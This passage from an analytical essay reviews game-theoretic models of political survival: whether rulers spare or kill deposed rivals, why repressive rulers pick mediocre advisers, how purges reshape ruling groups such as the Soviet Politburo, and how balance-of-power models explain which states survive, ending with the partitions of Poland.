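A better test of the theory would follow deposed leaders individually. The Archigos dataset, which Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza compiled, records how each leader left office and whether exile, prison or death followed. Researchers could use it to test whether, among countries with similar levels of political violence, a ruler who killed his predecessor is more likely to be killed by his successor than one who spared him. A simple correlation would not be enough, because civil war, ethnic hatred or an undisciplined army can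 cause both killings even if the reputation the ruler earned from the first had no effect on the second. The most informative comparison would be between rulers of the same country who had their predecessors at their mercy and those who took over after a natural death.

### How a country might come to spare its losers

Both customs can exist under identical conditions, so which one prevails must depend on something outside the equations. Rulers will not necessarily settle on mercy, even though it is better for all of them, because the first to show it bears the whole risk.

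In the 2026 model, Egorov and Sonin allow rulers and rivals to die of natural causes. If a ruler who has executed rivals dies this way, his successor and the next challenger may both have clean records, so neither has a particular reason to fear the other. The chain of executions can then end, but it will continue if the newcomers still expect rulers to execute their rivals.

A law may help change the expectation. Egorov and Sonin cite the proclamation of Telipinu, a Hittite king whose reign ended about 3,500 years ago. After describing a long series of revolts and murders at court, Telipinu ruled that nobody should kill high nobles in secret or without a trial before the council, and that the families of traitors should keep their lives and property. Egorov and Sonin suggest that the first rule was meant to prevent pre-emptive revolts and the second to keep a rebel's relatives from joining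 him out of fear. Telipinu had seized the throne from King Huzziya, who was killed even though Telipinu had ordered that nobody harm him.

No court could have enforced such a law against a victorious usurper. The law would be useful because everyone would learn at once what everyone else now expected, so a winner who spared his rival could hope to be spared in turn. The council also had a reason to support it, since nobles were likely to be among the next victims. Such a law is a more promising basis for restraint than a ruler's word, because the people who would have to act on the law are still there after he has gone.

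Rulers have also found ways to make a loser ineligible without killing him. Byzantine emperors blinded deposed rivals or forced them into monasteries, since by custom a mutilated man could not reign. Exile is milder, but it can be reversed, as Iturbide's return to Mexico shows. These methods make a living loser less dangerous, so mercy is possible even where new rivals are rare and the inequality above would fail. But they work by removing his chance of a comeback, and with it his ability to repay good treatment.

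### Repression that raises the ruler's own stakes

In the original game, a ruler's chance of winning a fight is fixed. In Egorov and Sonin's 2026 model, it depends on her choice of adviser. In each period, the ruler is vulnerable with probability q. She can choose a safe policy, which guarantees her survival but reduces her payoff by C, or a risky one, which avoids that reduction but leads to her overthrow if she is vulnerable. She doesn't know whether she is vulnerable, so she appoints an adviser, whose competence θ is the probability that he assesses the situation correctly.

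The adviser may lie. If he sees that the ruler is vulnerable, he can assure her that all is well, let her fall and collect a reward R from the new ruler. If he has misread the situation and she survives, she punishes him at a cost to him of π, whereas loyalty would have earned him a wage w. He betrays her only if the reward exceeds

w + (w + π)(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ).

Suppose that w and π are both 1 and q is 0.5. An adviser who is right 60% of the time needs a reward of more than 2.33 to betray his ruler, while one who is right 90% of the time needs only more than 1.22. The competent adviser is more dangerous because he can be more confident that a ruler who seems vulnerable is vulnerable, so he has less reason to fear that he is mistaken and will face her anger.

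A ruler gives more weight to loyalty when she has more to lose with the throne, and her own past executions increase that loss. In the earlier example with μ = 0.1 and D = 4.5, winning is worth 5.5 to both a merciful ruler and a killer, but the merciful ruler gives up 1 by losing and the killer gives up 10. Egorov and Sonin prove that higher stakes lead a ruler to choose a less competent adviser. They also prove that advisers are at least as competent in an equilibrium without repression as in a mixed one, and at least as competent in a mixed one as in one where every winner represses. Outside the peaceful equilibrium, more effective repression leads to less competent advisers.

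In the first version of the model, which Egorov and Sonin circulated in 2023, an adviser could raise false alarms but never overlooked a real danger. In the 2026 version he can make both mistakes, and the model still produces a vicious circle in which a ruler represses to reduce the threat, has more to lose as a result, surrounds herself with loyal but mediocre advisers and governs worse.

Egorov and Sonin use this to explain disasters such as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but their mathematics does not fully support the explanation. A less competent adviser leads the ruler to choose the safe but burdensome policy more often. She would accept that only if he also made her less likely to lose power, so the frightened ruler in the model is safer in each struggle than she would have been with a clever adviser, and her mistakes are needless precautions. To explain a catastrophic war, Egorov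 and Sonin add that the same mediocre people will also advise her on matters where her survival is not immediately at stake. This is plausible, but they support it with examples and do not derive it.

The examples are suggestive. Vladimir Putin has given high office to as many as seven of his former bodyguards, and he ignored military and foreign-policy experts who did not support the invasion of Ukraine. Egorov and Sonin also mention an apparent counterexample, Francisco Franco's appointment of capable economic reformers late in his rule in Spain, but note that repression had already fallen sharply. That order of events fits their theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that Franco felt safe by then and so both eased repression and hired better people.

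Dictators may also prefer loyal advisers because rulers trust fewer people as they grow old in office. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to test whether the quality of a ruler's advisers drops more after an execution or a wave of arrests than it does under rulers who have been in power just as long without either.

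## Ruling groups that can purge their own members

A usurper can decide alone whether to kill a captive king, but a member of a junta or politburo usually needs colleagues to help him get rid of another member. Those colleagues have to consider what he might do to them afterwards, and their fear of him can protect the target even if nobody would avenge the target's death.

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) work out which ruling groups would survive on this reasoning. They assume a country whose institutions are too weak to enforce promises, so members of a group cannot commit to sharing its income fairly or to leaving one another in place. Each person has a fixed amount of power, such as the number of guns he controls, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Elimination is permanent. Unlike the players in the game between rulers and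 deposed rivals, these players don't keep count of past killings and consider only who remains and how strong each person is.

### Testing whether a group will hold together

A smaller group can take over from a larger one if it has more than a share α of the larger group's power. When α is 1/2, the smaller group needs more power than the combined power of everyone it wants to remove. The final ruling group divides an income, for instance in proportion to power, so each member wants the others to have as little combined power as possible.

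Acemoglu and colleagues impose four axioms on the group that ends up ruling:

- Inclusion: it consists of people from the original group, and there is always at least one such outcome.
- Power: it is strong enough to take over from the original group.
- Self-enforcement: if it started out on its own, it would stay as it is.
- Rationality: if several groups meet these requirements, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get larger shares there.

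These axioms allow only one answer as long as no two groups have the same power. To find it, one starts with single people and works up to larger groups. A single person is always self-enforcing because there is nobody left to remove. A larger group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group strong enough to take over. Otherwise, the weakest such group takes over.

In a group of three people with powers 3, 4 and 5, and with α equal to 1/2, no one outweighs the other two, so any two could remove the third. But the stronger of the pair would then remove his partner. If 3 and 4 removed 5, for example, 4 would outweigh 3 and rule alone. So 3 refuses to help, even though his share of the income would rise from a quarter to three-sevenths if the pair lasted. He and 4 would both refuse to join 5 for the same reason. Since no pair would last, the trio is stable and nobody is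 removed.

Here 3 holds back because he needs 5 alive as a counterweight to 4. By the secrecy test from the first section, this restraint is not reciprocity, because 3 would still be left alone with 4 even if the two of them could kill 5 without anyone finding out who did it.

Acemoglu and colleagues check the axioms against a game in which the members act for themselves. A randomly chosen member proposes a group that includes him. The people in the proposed group vote one after another, and everyone outside it counts as a vote against. If the supporters have enough power, the proposed group eliminates the rest and the game starts again among the survivors. If they don't, another member makes a proposal. The game ends when a group votes to keep itself whole or when every member's proposal has failed. Each purge also reduces the payoff of the members who go through it by a very small amount.

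In every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, the group that the axioms select ends up ruling after at most one purge. The order in which people propose and vote doesn't change this. A farsighted group doesn't shrink one victim at a time, because anyone who foresaw becoming a later victim would have voted against the earlier purge.

### When the strongest member is the one to go

Now add a fourth person with power 10. He is stronger than any two of the others together but weaker than all three.

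| Possible new ruling group | Its power against the rest | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 10 alone | 10 against 12 | He cannot take over |
| 10 and one other | at least 13 against 9 | 10 removes his partner |
| 10 and two others | at least 17 against 5 | 10 removes both partners |
| Two of 3, 4 and 5 | at most 9 against 13 | They cannot take over |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 12 against 10 | The trio stays together |

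Nobody can safely ally with the member whose power is 10, but the members with powers 3, 4 and 5 can safely ally with each other, so they remove him. He would survive only if his power exceeded 12, their combined power, because he could then rule alone.

The strongest person isn't always removed. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest form the only trio that passes the test, because 4 and 7 together outweigh 10. They remove the weakest member, whose support they don't need. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the most powerful person survives only if he can win alone or is weak enough to be a safe partner in a smaller group.

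A strong member might therefore want to give up some of his power. *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) considers a junta whose members have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 7.5, in which the first three would remove the strongest. Raising his power to 11.5 would not help him, but lowering it to between 4 and 5 would. At 4.5, he forms the weakest stable trio with the members who have powers of 3 and 4, and together they remove the member with 5. He then gets 39% of the income instead of nothing.

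This raises a commitment problem that the example leaves out. Once 5 is gone, the disarmed member could rule alone if he got his old guns back, since 7.5 is more than 3 and 4 have together. His partners should accept him only if they can see that the guns have been destroyed or are held by somebody else.

### Why one death can lead to a purge

If the members are nearly equal, so that any larger group outweighs any smaller one, whether a group survives depends mainly on its size. A group of two collapses because one member is slightly stronger and can remove the other. A group of three survives. A group of four, five or six shrinks to three because it contains a trio that can remove the others and then stay together.

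A group of seven is safe again because no three members outweigh the other four. Four, five or six members could outweigh the rest, but a group of that size would then shrink to three, so those who expect to be left out vote against the first purge. The next stable size is 15, the smallest group in which seven members are less than half. Under majority rule, the stable sizes are 2^k − 1 for positive whole numbers k: 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on.

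Suppose that seven leaders have powers of 100, 101, 102, 104, 108, 116 and 132. If the strongest dies of a heart attack, the other six have a total power of 631, and any trio with more than half of that can purge the rest. The weakest such trio consists of 100, 101 and 116, with a total of 317. These three remove the other three, although none of the six has become stronger, weaker or more ambitious. The share of income going to the member with power 116 rises from 15% before the death to 37% after the purge.

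Acemoglu and colleagues prove that under majority rule, adding or removing any one member makes a self-enforcing group unstable. If two separate stable groups merged, the stronger could remove the other, so the merged group would be unstable. A single person is a stable group, so adding one person to any stable group is such a merger. The same reasoning applies when a member dies. If one member of a group of seven died and the six survivors were stable, the original seven would have been a merger of the six and a single person, so they could not have been stable.

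The proof assumes that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is. In the example, the conspirators outweigh their victims by 317 to 314. Political power is hard to measure, and few plotters would risk their lives on a margin of about 1%, so real groups may be less fragile than the example suggests.

Making purges harder to carry out can leave a member more exposed. Suppose that a purge requires 58% of the power in a group whose members have power 3, 4 and 5. Members 3 and 4 together have just enough to remove 5, with 7 out of 12. Once they are a pair, 4 has only 57% of the power and can't remove 3, as it could under majority rule. Because 3 would be safe in the pair, 3 agrees to help remove 5. With nearly equal members and a threshold of 60%, the stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12, so a group of three, which is stable under majority rule, loses a member.

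### Impatience and one-man rule

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that juntas tend to shrink to one man because members plot to gain power, and each time either the others remove the plotter or the plotter takes sole charge. In their paper on juntas, Acemoglu and colleagues test this argument in a game without a fixed end, in which the current rulers share an income in every period. If the players are patient enough, a junta whose members have power 3, 4 and 5 survives. If they care almost only about the present, every junta ends with one ruler.

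The weakest member is the first to give way to impatience. He gets 3/12 of the income in every period if the trio survives. If he joins 4, he gets 3/7 for one period and nothing afterwards. Leaving aside any further loss from being killed, he joins if

(1 − δ) × 3/7 > 3/12,

which means that his discount factor δ is below 5/12. He would join 5 only if it were below 1/3, because his share in that pair is smaller. The member with power 4 would join 5 only if it were below 1/4. So the patience of the weakest member protects the strongest one, who has no way of protecting himself if the other two agree.

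The junta paper compares this result with a legislature, where members outside the governing coalition keep their votes. There, 3 and 4 instead form a government and leave 5 out. If 4 later tries to drop 3, 5 can still vote against it, so 3 risks much less by joining. In general, the ruling coalition has at least as much power without democratic institutions as in the legislature. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that this doesn't make dictatorships more inclusive overall, because fewer people may be contenders for power to begin with.

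Exclusion from the junta is permanent, so the conspirators would lose their victim as a future ally, and this protects him from being excluded. In the legislature, a member is easier to exclude, but he loses only office and income and may return when the coalition changes.

### A king who needs his council's votes

*Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers* (Li, Roland and Xie, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about councils that vote on purges. Its model has a king and at least two ordinary council members, each with an asset that pays an income. In every period, any member may fight for the throne. A fight destroys the assets of everyone who takes part, and the losers leave the game. The winner, or the old king if nobody fought, can then propose to persecute some members, chosen at random, and sell their property. The council can block the proposal with e votes.

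Members who are not on the king's list of victims let his proposal pass. If there are four ordinary members and three votes can block the king, he lists two of them. Those two vote against the proposal, the other two vote for it, and the king takes the victims' property. He always persecutes e − 1 people, where e is the number of votes needed to block him.

This is the opposite of what happened in the trio, where the weaker accomplice refused to help. In the coalition model, purged members are not replaced, so each purge changes who can remove whom. In the council, newcomers fill the empty seats at once, so the survivors face the same danger in the next period even if they vote to save a colleague. The result also depends on Li and colleagues' assumption that an indifferent member votes yes. Even a slight dislike of persecution could change these votes unless the king found a way to buy them.

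The prospect of confiscating property also makes the throne worth fighting for. Suppose the council has five seats including the king's, everyone who fights has the same chance of winning, and a king can persecute one person in each period and recover half the value of the victim's asset. An ordinary member then does better by fighting if everyone else fights and δ is above about 0.95. A higher δ means that members are more patient, but it also raises the market price of an asset that pays an income for many years, and so raises what a king can gain by confiscating it. Li and colleagues note that the high price produces the result, and that the members' own patience works slightly against it.

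As δ approaches 1, all members fight for the throne in every period under any rule except unanimity. Under unanimity, any one member can veto a persecution, so the king can persecute nobody. The throne is then worth nothing, and nobody fights for it.

The outcome also depends on who can propose a change to the voting rule. If the king has this power and the current rule requires less than unanimity, he proposes dictatorship and the council approves. The members expect to fight for the throne anyway, so each wants the winner's prize to be as large as possible. If an ordinary member has this power instead, the council adopts unanimity and keeps it.

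A court may be able to replace the individual veto. Li, Roland and Xie (2023), in the later version of *Hobbesian Wars and Separation of Powers*, find that a judiciary that reviews persecutions can keep the peace if the elite is closely connected and the judges cannot later join the executive. A judge who might become king has a reason to leave the king's powers intact.

### When nobody knows who will be next

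In the trio of 3, 4 and 5, everybody knows which of two conspirators would remove the other. Now suppose that A, B and C are so close in power that nobody can be sure. They share an income of 1 equally. A and B can remove C, after which one of them will remove the other and take everything. Let q be the chance that a conspirator gives himself of being the survivor, and let D be his loss from elimination, measured in the same units as the income. He joins the conspiracy if

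q − (1 − q)D > 1/3.

If B knows that he will be next, his q is 0 and he refuses at any D. A wants to attack C but cannot do it alone, so C is safe. If A and B are equally likely to be next, they attack C when D < 1/3, so they attack if elimination means a comfortable retirement but not if it means death. Uncertainty about who will be next therefore weakens restraint, because each conspirator can hope it will be the other.

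As long as A and B agree on the odds, their chances add up to 1, and the one with the lower chance decides whether the plot goes ahead. He never joins if his chance is 1/3 or less, and he is hardest to deter when the chances are even. A D of 1/3 or more is therefore enough to protect C whatever the odds.

Overconfidence removes this limit. The table shows what happens if each conspirator believes their own chance of surviving is q, which is an overestimate for at least one of them when q is above one half.

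| Chance each conspirator gives himself, q | Both join if D is below |
|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | never |
| 0.4 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.22 |
| 0.8 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 5.67 |

At 0.8, each of them is willing to risk losing more than twice the total the group has to divide. Men who reached the top of a dictatorship by outmanoeuvring rivals may well overestimate their chances of doing it again.

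The calculation so far assumes that a member who refuses goes on enjoying his third of the income. But C may be making B the same offer that B has just made to A. Let D be 1 and the chances even, so that joining a plot is worth 0. If A refuses and there is a probability r that B and C then join forces against him, refusing is worth

(1 − r)/3 − r, or 1/3 − 4r/3.

A therefore joins if r is above 1/4. At this value of D, he would have left C alone if he had felt safe. Fear of being left out can start a purge among people who all prefer the existing arrangement, and a rumour of a plot may be enough to cause a real one.

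### Random shocks to power

The coalition model has no shocks, and Acemoglu and colleagues name shocks as one of the main problems for later work. *Political Economy in a Changing World*, cited earlier for its finding that fear of radicals can lead to repression, is their most general attempt to include them. In this model, several groups range from left to right, and a random event can change who has power. The groups with political rights can repress others or readmit them, and they foresee how each step will affect later ones.

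A central idea is the slippery slope. A group of players may have the power to make a change they would all like, but not make it because it would give someone else the power to make a further change. For the same reason, 3 refuses to join 4 against 5.

A simplified model of Russia with a tsar, moderates and Bolsheviks illustrates the effect of shocks. If the Bolsheviks have no chance of seizing power, moderates who govern a democracy don't repress anyone, because they expect to go on setting policy. If the Bolsheviks do have a chance, the moderates may turn to repression. The tsar, however, may become more willing to give the moderates rights when the Bolsheviks are stronger, because the moderates are then less likely to join the Bolsheviks against him.

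Radicals who get a chance to seize power are more likely to repress everyone else if there are fewer political situations in which they could control events. They may be unable to act later, so they make their position permanent while they can. An uncertain hold on power may therefore fail to make a party behave moderately. Among parties that alternate in office, an expected loss of power encouraged sharing because the incumbent could not prevent the loss.

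Acemoglu and colleagues also find that repression by one group encourages repression by others. If the moderates expect the Bolsheviks to repress them, they have less to lose by repressing the Bolsheviks first, much as A had less to lose by joining a plot when he expected B and C to form one.

The timing of a shock can also matter. Suppose a threat to democracy affects only what would happen under constitutions more democratic than the present one. If the country has already settled on its present constitution, the threat will not drive it back to a less democratic one, but an earlier threat might have stopped it from getting that far. These results apply less directly to groups whose members kill one another, because in this framework a repressed group can regain its rights.

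### The Soviet leadership

Acemoglu and colleagues use the Politburo, the committee of senior Communists that ran the Soviet Union, as their main historical example. Of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952, only 12 were alive at the end of that period. The Politburo itself decided on 17 executions, and there were also two suicides, one death in prison after an arrest and one assassination. Only one man, Grigory Petrovsky, left the Politburo and survived, so losing a place in it was about as final as the model assumes.

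They represent the leadership by five people with powers 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, where 20 is Stalin and 10 is Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police. The other four outweigh Stalin by 22 to 20. But if they removed him, the three weakest would outweigh Beria by 12 to 10 and remove him too, so Beria has no reason to take part and Stalin survives. If any of the four dies, however, Stalin outweighs the rest and can rule alone.

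Acemoglu and colleagues use this to interpret the purges of the late 1930s. They say that the suicides of Mikhail Tomsky and Sergo Ordzhonikidze altered the balance of power, and that 11 current or former Politburo members were executed in less than a year. But Tomsky's death cannot have changed much inside the Politburo, because he had lost his seat in 1930, six years before he shot himself. The example also implies that Stalin would remove everybody else, yet Molotov, Kaganovich, Voroshilov and Mikoyan all kept their places.

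Some of the victims had helped with earlier purges. Vlas Chubar, Stanislav Kosior and Pavel Postyshev had voted in 1937 for the execution of Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov, and all three were shot in 1939. This supports the idea that helping with a purge doesn't make a person safe, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that people foresee this and refuse to help. The three may have been impatient or overconfident, but they may also have known that voting against Stalin would get them arrested, a risk that is absent from the model.

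The death of Andrei Zhdanov in 1948 is a better example of a natural death that leads to a purge. No Politburo member had been executed for nine years. After Zhdanov's heart attack, Beria and Georgy Malenkov were able to have his associates in the government killed, including Nikolai Voznesensky, a full member of the Politburo, who was shot in 1950. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that rivalry between two factions could also explain this. No purge followed when Mikhail Kalinin, another full member, died in 1946, or when Beria and Malenkov became full members that same year, although in the theory adding a member also makes a stable group unstable.

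In the autumn of 1952, Stalin accused Molotov and Mikoyan of being enemies of the people, and the other leaders blocked a possible trial. Their resistance fits the theory better than anything in the 1930s. They had little reason to like Molotov, but they had seen how one trial led to the next, and each of them needed enough colleagues alive to resist Stalin. Stalin died the following March, so nobody knows how long they could have held out.

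Stalin's death left Beria as the strongest man in the country. Within four months his colleagues had him arrested with the army's help, and he was shot in December. Malenkov, his former ally, joined the plot. This matches the example, in which the members with power 3, 4 and 5 remove the one with 10 once the one with 20 has gone. But Acemoglu and colleagues chose the numbers knowing the outcome, and Beria's colleagues had a more specific reason to fear him, since he controlled the police and had files on all of them. To test the model properly, researchers would have to estimate each leader's power beforehand, perhaps from the armed forces, ministries and party offices he controlled, and then predict the victim.

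The trio in the example would also have stayed together, but the real winners soon turned on each other. In June 1957, seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev. If the members had been nearly equal in power, the plot should have worked, since seven was both a majority and a stable size. Khrushchev insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him, and it took his side. People outside the plot still had votes, as in the legislature of the junta paper.

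Khrushchev spared the men who had tried to remove him. Molotov became ambassador to Mongolia, Malenkov ran a power station in Kazakhstan, and Kaganovich managed a potash works in the Urals. When the Presidium removed Khrushchev himself in 1964, he received a pension and died of a heart attack seven years later. The coalition model cannot explain this change, because it gives a member who loses his place the same payoff whether he retires or dies. The custom of sparing defeated rivals, discussed in the previous section, explains it better.

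If the loser of a power struggle can expect a pension, D in the inequality for A, B and C is small, and a conspirator needs only slightly better than a one-in-three chance of winning. Soviet leaders after 1953 had less to fear from losing, which may have made them readier to move against a colleague. The removals of 1957 and 1964 fit this, though two cases are not much evidence.

Later deaths in office count against the theory's claim about group size. Andrei Grechko died in 1976, Fyodor Kulakov in 1978 and Mikhail Suslov in January 1982, all as full members of the Politburo. Three general secretaries then died between November 1982 and March 1985. None of these deaths led the survivors to purge the group down to seven or three members. By then, the Politburo had rules and habits for replacing members and usually treated a death as a vacancy to fill.

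## States that preserve weaker states to balance stronger ones

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of ruling groups, a purged member's guns disappear with him, but a state that conquers another takes over the other's land, taxpayers and often soldiers. A state that helps to eliminate a neighbour therefore has to worry about how much its ally will gain, because the ally may become strong enough to conquer it next.

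This worry underlies the balance of power, the old idea that states survive because others will join forces against any state that threatens to dominate them all. In the 1980s, political scientists began using game theory to work out whether self-interest alone would produce such a balance, and which states it would protect.

### What the models assume

Each state's resources measure both its wealth and its strength. In the basic models, total resources are fixed, so one state can grow only by taking resources from another. Any coalition with more than half of the total can defeat the other states and take everything they have. No court or world government enforces agreements, so allies may turn on each other at any time.

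Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, add that national leaders want more resources but also care about their country's survival. They call a system of states system-stable if no state's existence is in danger, and resource-stable if no state is in danger of losing any resources. If a country must give up two provinces but keeps its independence, the system may still be system-stable, but it is not resource-stable.

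Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, studies a game in which each state can see what the others have done before it moves. Conquest takes time in this game, and so does redirecting an army from one enemy to another.

### An attack that stops halfway

Suppose states A, B and C have 120, 100 and 80 units of resources. The total is 300, so a state with more than 150 can conquer the rest. No state has that much, but any two together do.

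A and B attack C. C cannot hold off both, so it fights B and leaves A unopposed. A can take 30 units before it reaches 150, and with any more it could defeat B and C together. B therefore has to change sides before A passes 150, even though the attack on C is succeeding. How much C has left by then depends on how fast A can seize resources and how fast B can turn its army around.

Wagner considers the exact amount less important than why C survives. C survives because B cannot stop its own ally from profiting too much from the division of the victim. He suggests that the American-Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany may be an example.

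A and B could in principle agree to eliminate C and finish with 150 units each, so that neither could defeat the other. But A would have to take exactly 30 units and B exactly 50. If A took 31, it would then eliminate B.

The political scientists Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that a victim may do better by giving up resources before the fighting starts. C can give A 30 units at once, which raises A to 150 and leaves C with 50. A cannot then safely expect to get more by fighting. To survive, the victim always gives up least by making the transfer to the stronger of the two attackers, because that attacker needs less to reach half the total.

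| Threatened state | Cheapest payment | A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A (120) | 50 to B | 70, 150, 80 |
| B (100) | 30 to A | 150, 70, 80 |
| C (80) | 30 to A | 150, 100, 50 |

A state threatened by the other two gives up the most if it is the strongest, because it cannot transfer resources to itself. The threatened state has something left as long as no state starts with more than half the total resources. It keeps half the total minus the resources of the attacker it gave nothing to, so C keeps 150 − 100 = 50.

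Wagner replies that the payment settles the outcome only if B cannot respond before C completes it. If B has time, it can offer to join C in attacking A. C would prefer this, because A would then bear the losses.

Once A has 150 units, the other two together have exactly as many, so A can't defeat them. B can't safely attack C either, because A could join in, take a few units and end up with more than half the total. For the same reason, B must defend C if A attacks it, for B's own safety and whether or not C would ever return the favour. The threat to punish an attempt to eliminate C is credible because the third state that would carry it out would be in danger itself.

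The peaceful arrangement here is very unequal. Wagner finds more generally that the more stable peaceful distributions of power are unequal. He also finds that conflict of interest promotes stability. If B gained from A's growth, say through trade, it would have less reason to rescue C.

### States that no coalition needs

Niou and Ordeshook call a state essential if at least one coalition would win with it and lose without it. In their 1986 theory, a system is system-stable if every state is essential. An inessential state is in danger because the others never need it to form a winning coalition.

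With three states, each is essential as long as none has more than half the total, because any two can then outweigh the third and neither could do so alone. With four states, one can be inessential even if none has more than half. The table shows two four-state systems in which the weakest state, D, has 15 of the 300 units.

| A, B, C and D | A and D together | B and C together | Is D essential? |
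|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 95, 90, 15 | 115 | 185 | No |
| 140, 80, 65, 15 | 155 | 145 | Yes |

When A, B and C are nearly equal, any two of them win without D's help. When A has 140 and B and C have 145 between them, each side needs D to get past 150. D is equally weak in both systems, but it is safer in the second, where A is close to dominating everyone. If A had exactly half the total, even a state with a single unit would be essential.

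This result helps to explain a disagreement about the best number of states. Wagner proves that a system of two to five states can be stable, and concludes that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. Niou and Ordeshook's test favours no particular number, since it checks only whether every state is essential, but it is harder to pass with four states than with three. Two states are safe only if they have exactly equal resources, and three are safe whenever none has more than half. If every division of resources among four states is equally likely, the weakest state is inessential in half of the divisions where no state has a majority.

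An inessential state may still survive. Suppose A, B, C and D have resources of 100, 95, 90 and 15. B and C may oppose an attack on D because they don't want A to have 115. Whether they would fight to prevent it depends on what the conquest would lead to, and in this case they would still be essential afterward. They might also ask for a share. If A, B and C each took five units, they would have 105, 100 and 95, and all three would be as safe as before. B and C could therefore oppose A's conquest of D and still accept D's elimination.

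The 1986 theory used ideas from cooperative game theory, which often assumes that coalitions can keep their agreements. *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) models states without outside enforcement, where each state must find it worthwhile to carry out its own threats. The paper concludes only that a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty in at least one abstract world, which Niou and Ordeshook compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

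Ordeshook, Niou and Rose add economic growth, the costs of war and geography to the analysis in their 1989 book *The Balance of Power*. Geography can remove the protection that an essential state seems to have, because an ally whose army cannot reach the battlefield adds nothing to a coalition, however large that army is.

### When the stronger side may lose

In these models, 151 units always defeat 149. Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study what happens when the weaker side has a chance. An attacking side with strength a defeats a defending side with strength d with probability

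a^α/(a^α + d^α).

The number α measures how decisive strength is. When α is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. The other rules are those of the theory of ruling groups, with income shared in proportion to strength.

Suppose again that A, B and C have strengths of 120, 100 and 80, and that α is 2. B's share in peace is 33%. If A and B attack C, they win 88% of the time. A will then turn on B, as B knows, but B has a 41% chance of winning that fight. B's overall chance of taking everything is therefore 36%, which is more than its share in peace, so it joins the attack. If the stronger side always won, B would refuse. Here too, uncertainty about who would be next leaves C unprotected.

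Making strength more decisive doesn't necessarily bring peace. At α = 5, no two of these three would agree to attack the third, but B can attack A without C's agreement. C then has a 15% chance of being the final winner if it stays out and 22% if it joins B, so it joins, although it would have had a 27% chance in peace. B's chance rises from 33% to 67%. Polborn and Polborn find that peace among three is relatively rare and requires substantial differences in strength between all three and a value of α that is neither too high nor too low.

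They designed the model for struggles within a regime and do not claim that it settles questions about war between states, though they see similar patterns there. One of their examples lies between the two. Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus divided the Roman world among themselves, and Lepidus was clearly the weakest. When Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC, Antony did not intervene, and Octavian later defeated Antony as well. Antony's inaction was a mistake according to balance-of-power theory, but he may have thought he could beat Octavian alone.

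Data on real wars also suggest that uncertainty matters. Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, remarks that nobody had yet tested the formal balance-of-power models against history. Kim's data for 1648 to 1815 show that great powers were more likely to fight when the rival sides were roughly equal. The estimated probability of war is about 34 percentage points higher for equal sides than for the most unequal sides in the data. This fits poorly with the prediction that peace holds when one state exactly matches all the others. In the model, equality makes an attack pointless, but real leaders on both sides may expect to win an even contest. Even if the models' predictions about peace are wrong, their predictions about survival could still be right, because a war between great powers may end without eliminating any state.

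### Bargaining among three states

States that can all foresee how a war would end might agree on the result without fighting. *Multilateral War Bargaining* (Krainin 2014) models three states that negotiate once and know each other's strength. They always avoid war, but the threat of it determines who allies with whom. A strong ally makes for a stronger threat against the outsider but demands a larger share of what the alliance gets. A state therefore sides with the weak (balances) when a partner's extra resources would leave it with less, and joins the strong (bandwagons) when they would leave it with more.

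B's choice between allying with the strong state, A, and the weak one, C, can be close. Suppose that allies divide their gains in proportion to strength and don't turn on each other, and that Polborn and Polborn's formula gives the chance of winning. When α is 2, B can expect 40% of the total with A and 38% with C, so it joins A against C. When α is 4, it can expect 45% with A and 46% with C, so it joins C to balance A.

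Gallop (2016), in *More Dangerous Than Dyads*, reaches the opposite conclusion about war. Two states that know each other's strength and can keep their promises always have some agreement that both prefer to fighting. In Gallop's game with three bargainers, war can happen under the same conditions, possibly because two of the three can often do better by joining against the third, whatever division is proposed. Krainin avoids this problem by looking for stable alliances, which always exist under his assumptions.

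Neither model lets a weak state give up its independence in return for protection, but McDonald and Galambos (2024) include this option in *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation*. In their model, one state offers to merge with a weaker one, which would gain military protection but pay higher taxes and lose control of its foreign policy. A third state sees whether the two have merged and then decides whether to attack. In simulations of thousands of randomly generated sets of states, mergers to deter an invader are between 2.5 and 5 times as common as mergers for economic gain. McDonald and Galambos also find that two-party models tend to overestimate war because they leave out the protection that a third party can offer.

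Such a merger may be far better than conquest for the weak state's people. But a system that stays peaceful this way is not stable in Niou and Ordeshook's sense, because a state has lost its sovereignty. A decline in wars is therefore not good evidence that the balance of power protects weak states.

### The partitions of Poland

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest countries in Europe in 1772. By the end of 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided all of it among themselves. The table gives the approximate area each took, in thousands of square kilometres.

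| Year | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92 | 36 | 83 |
| 1793 | 250 | 58 | 0 |
| 1795 | 120 | 48 | 47 |

The first partition of Poland grew out of an attempt to keep the balance of power. Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its advance towards the Danube alarmed Austria. Frederick II of Prussia promoted a settlement in which Russia moderated its demands on the Ottomans and all three powers took land from Poland, so that none was left with nothing while the others grew.

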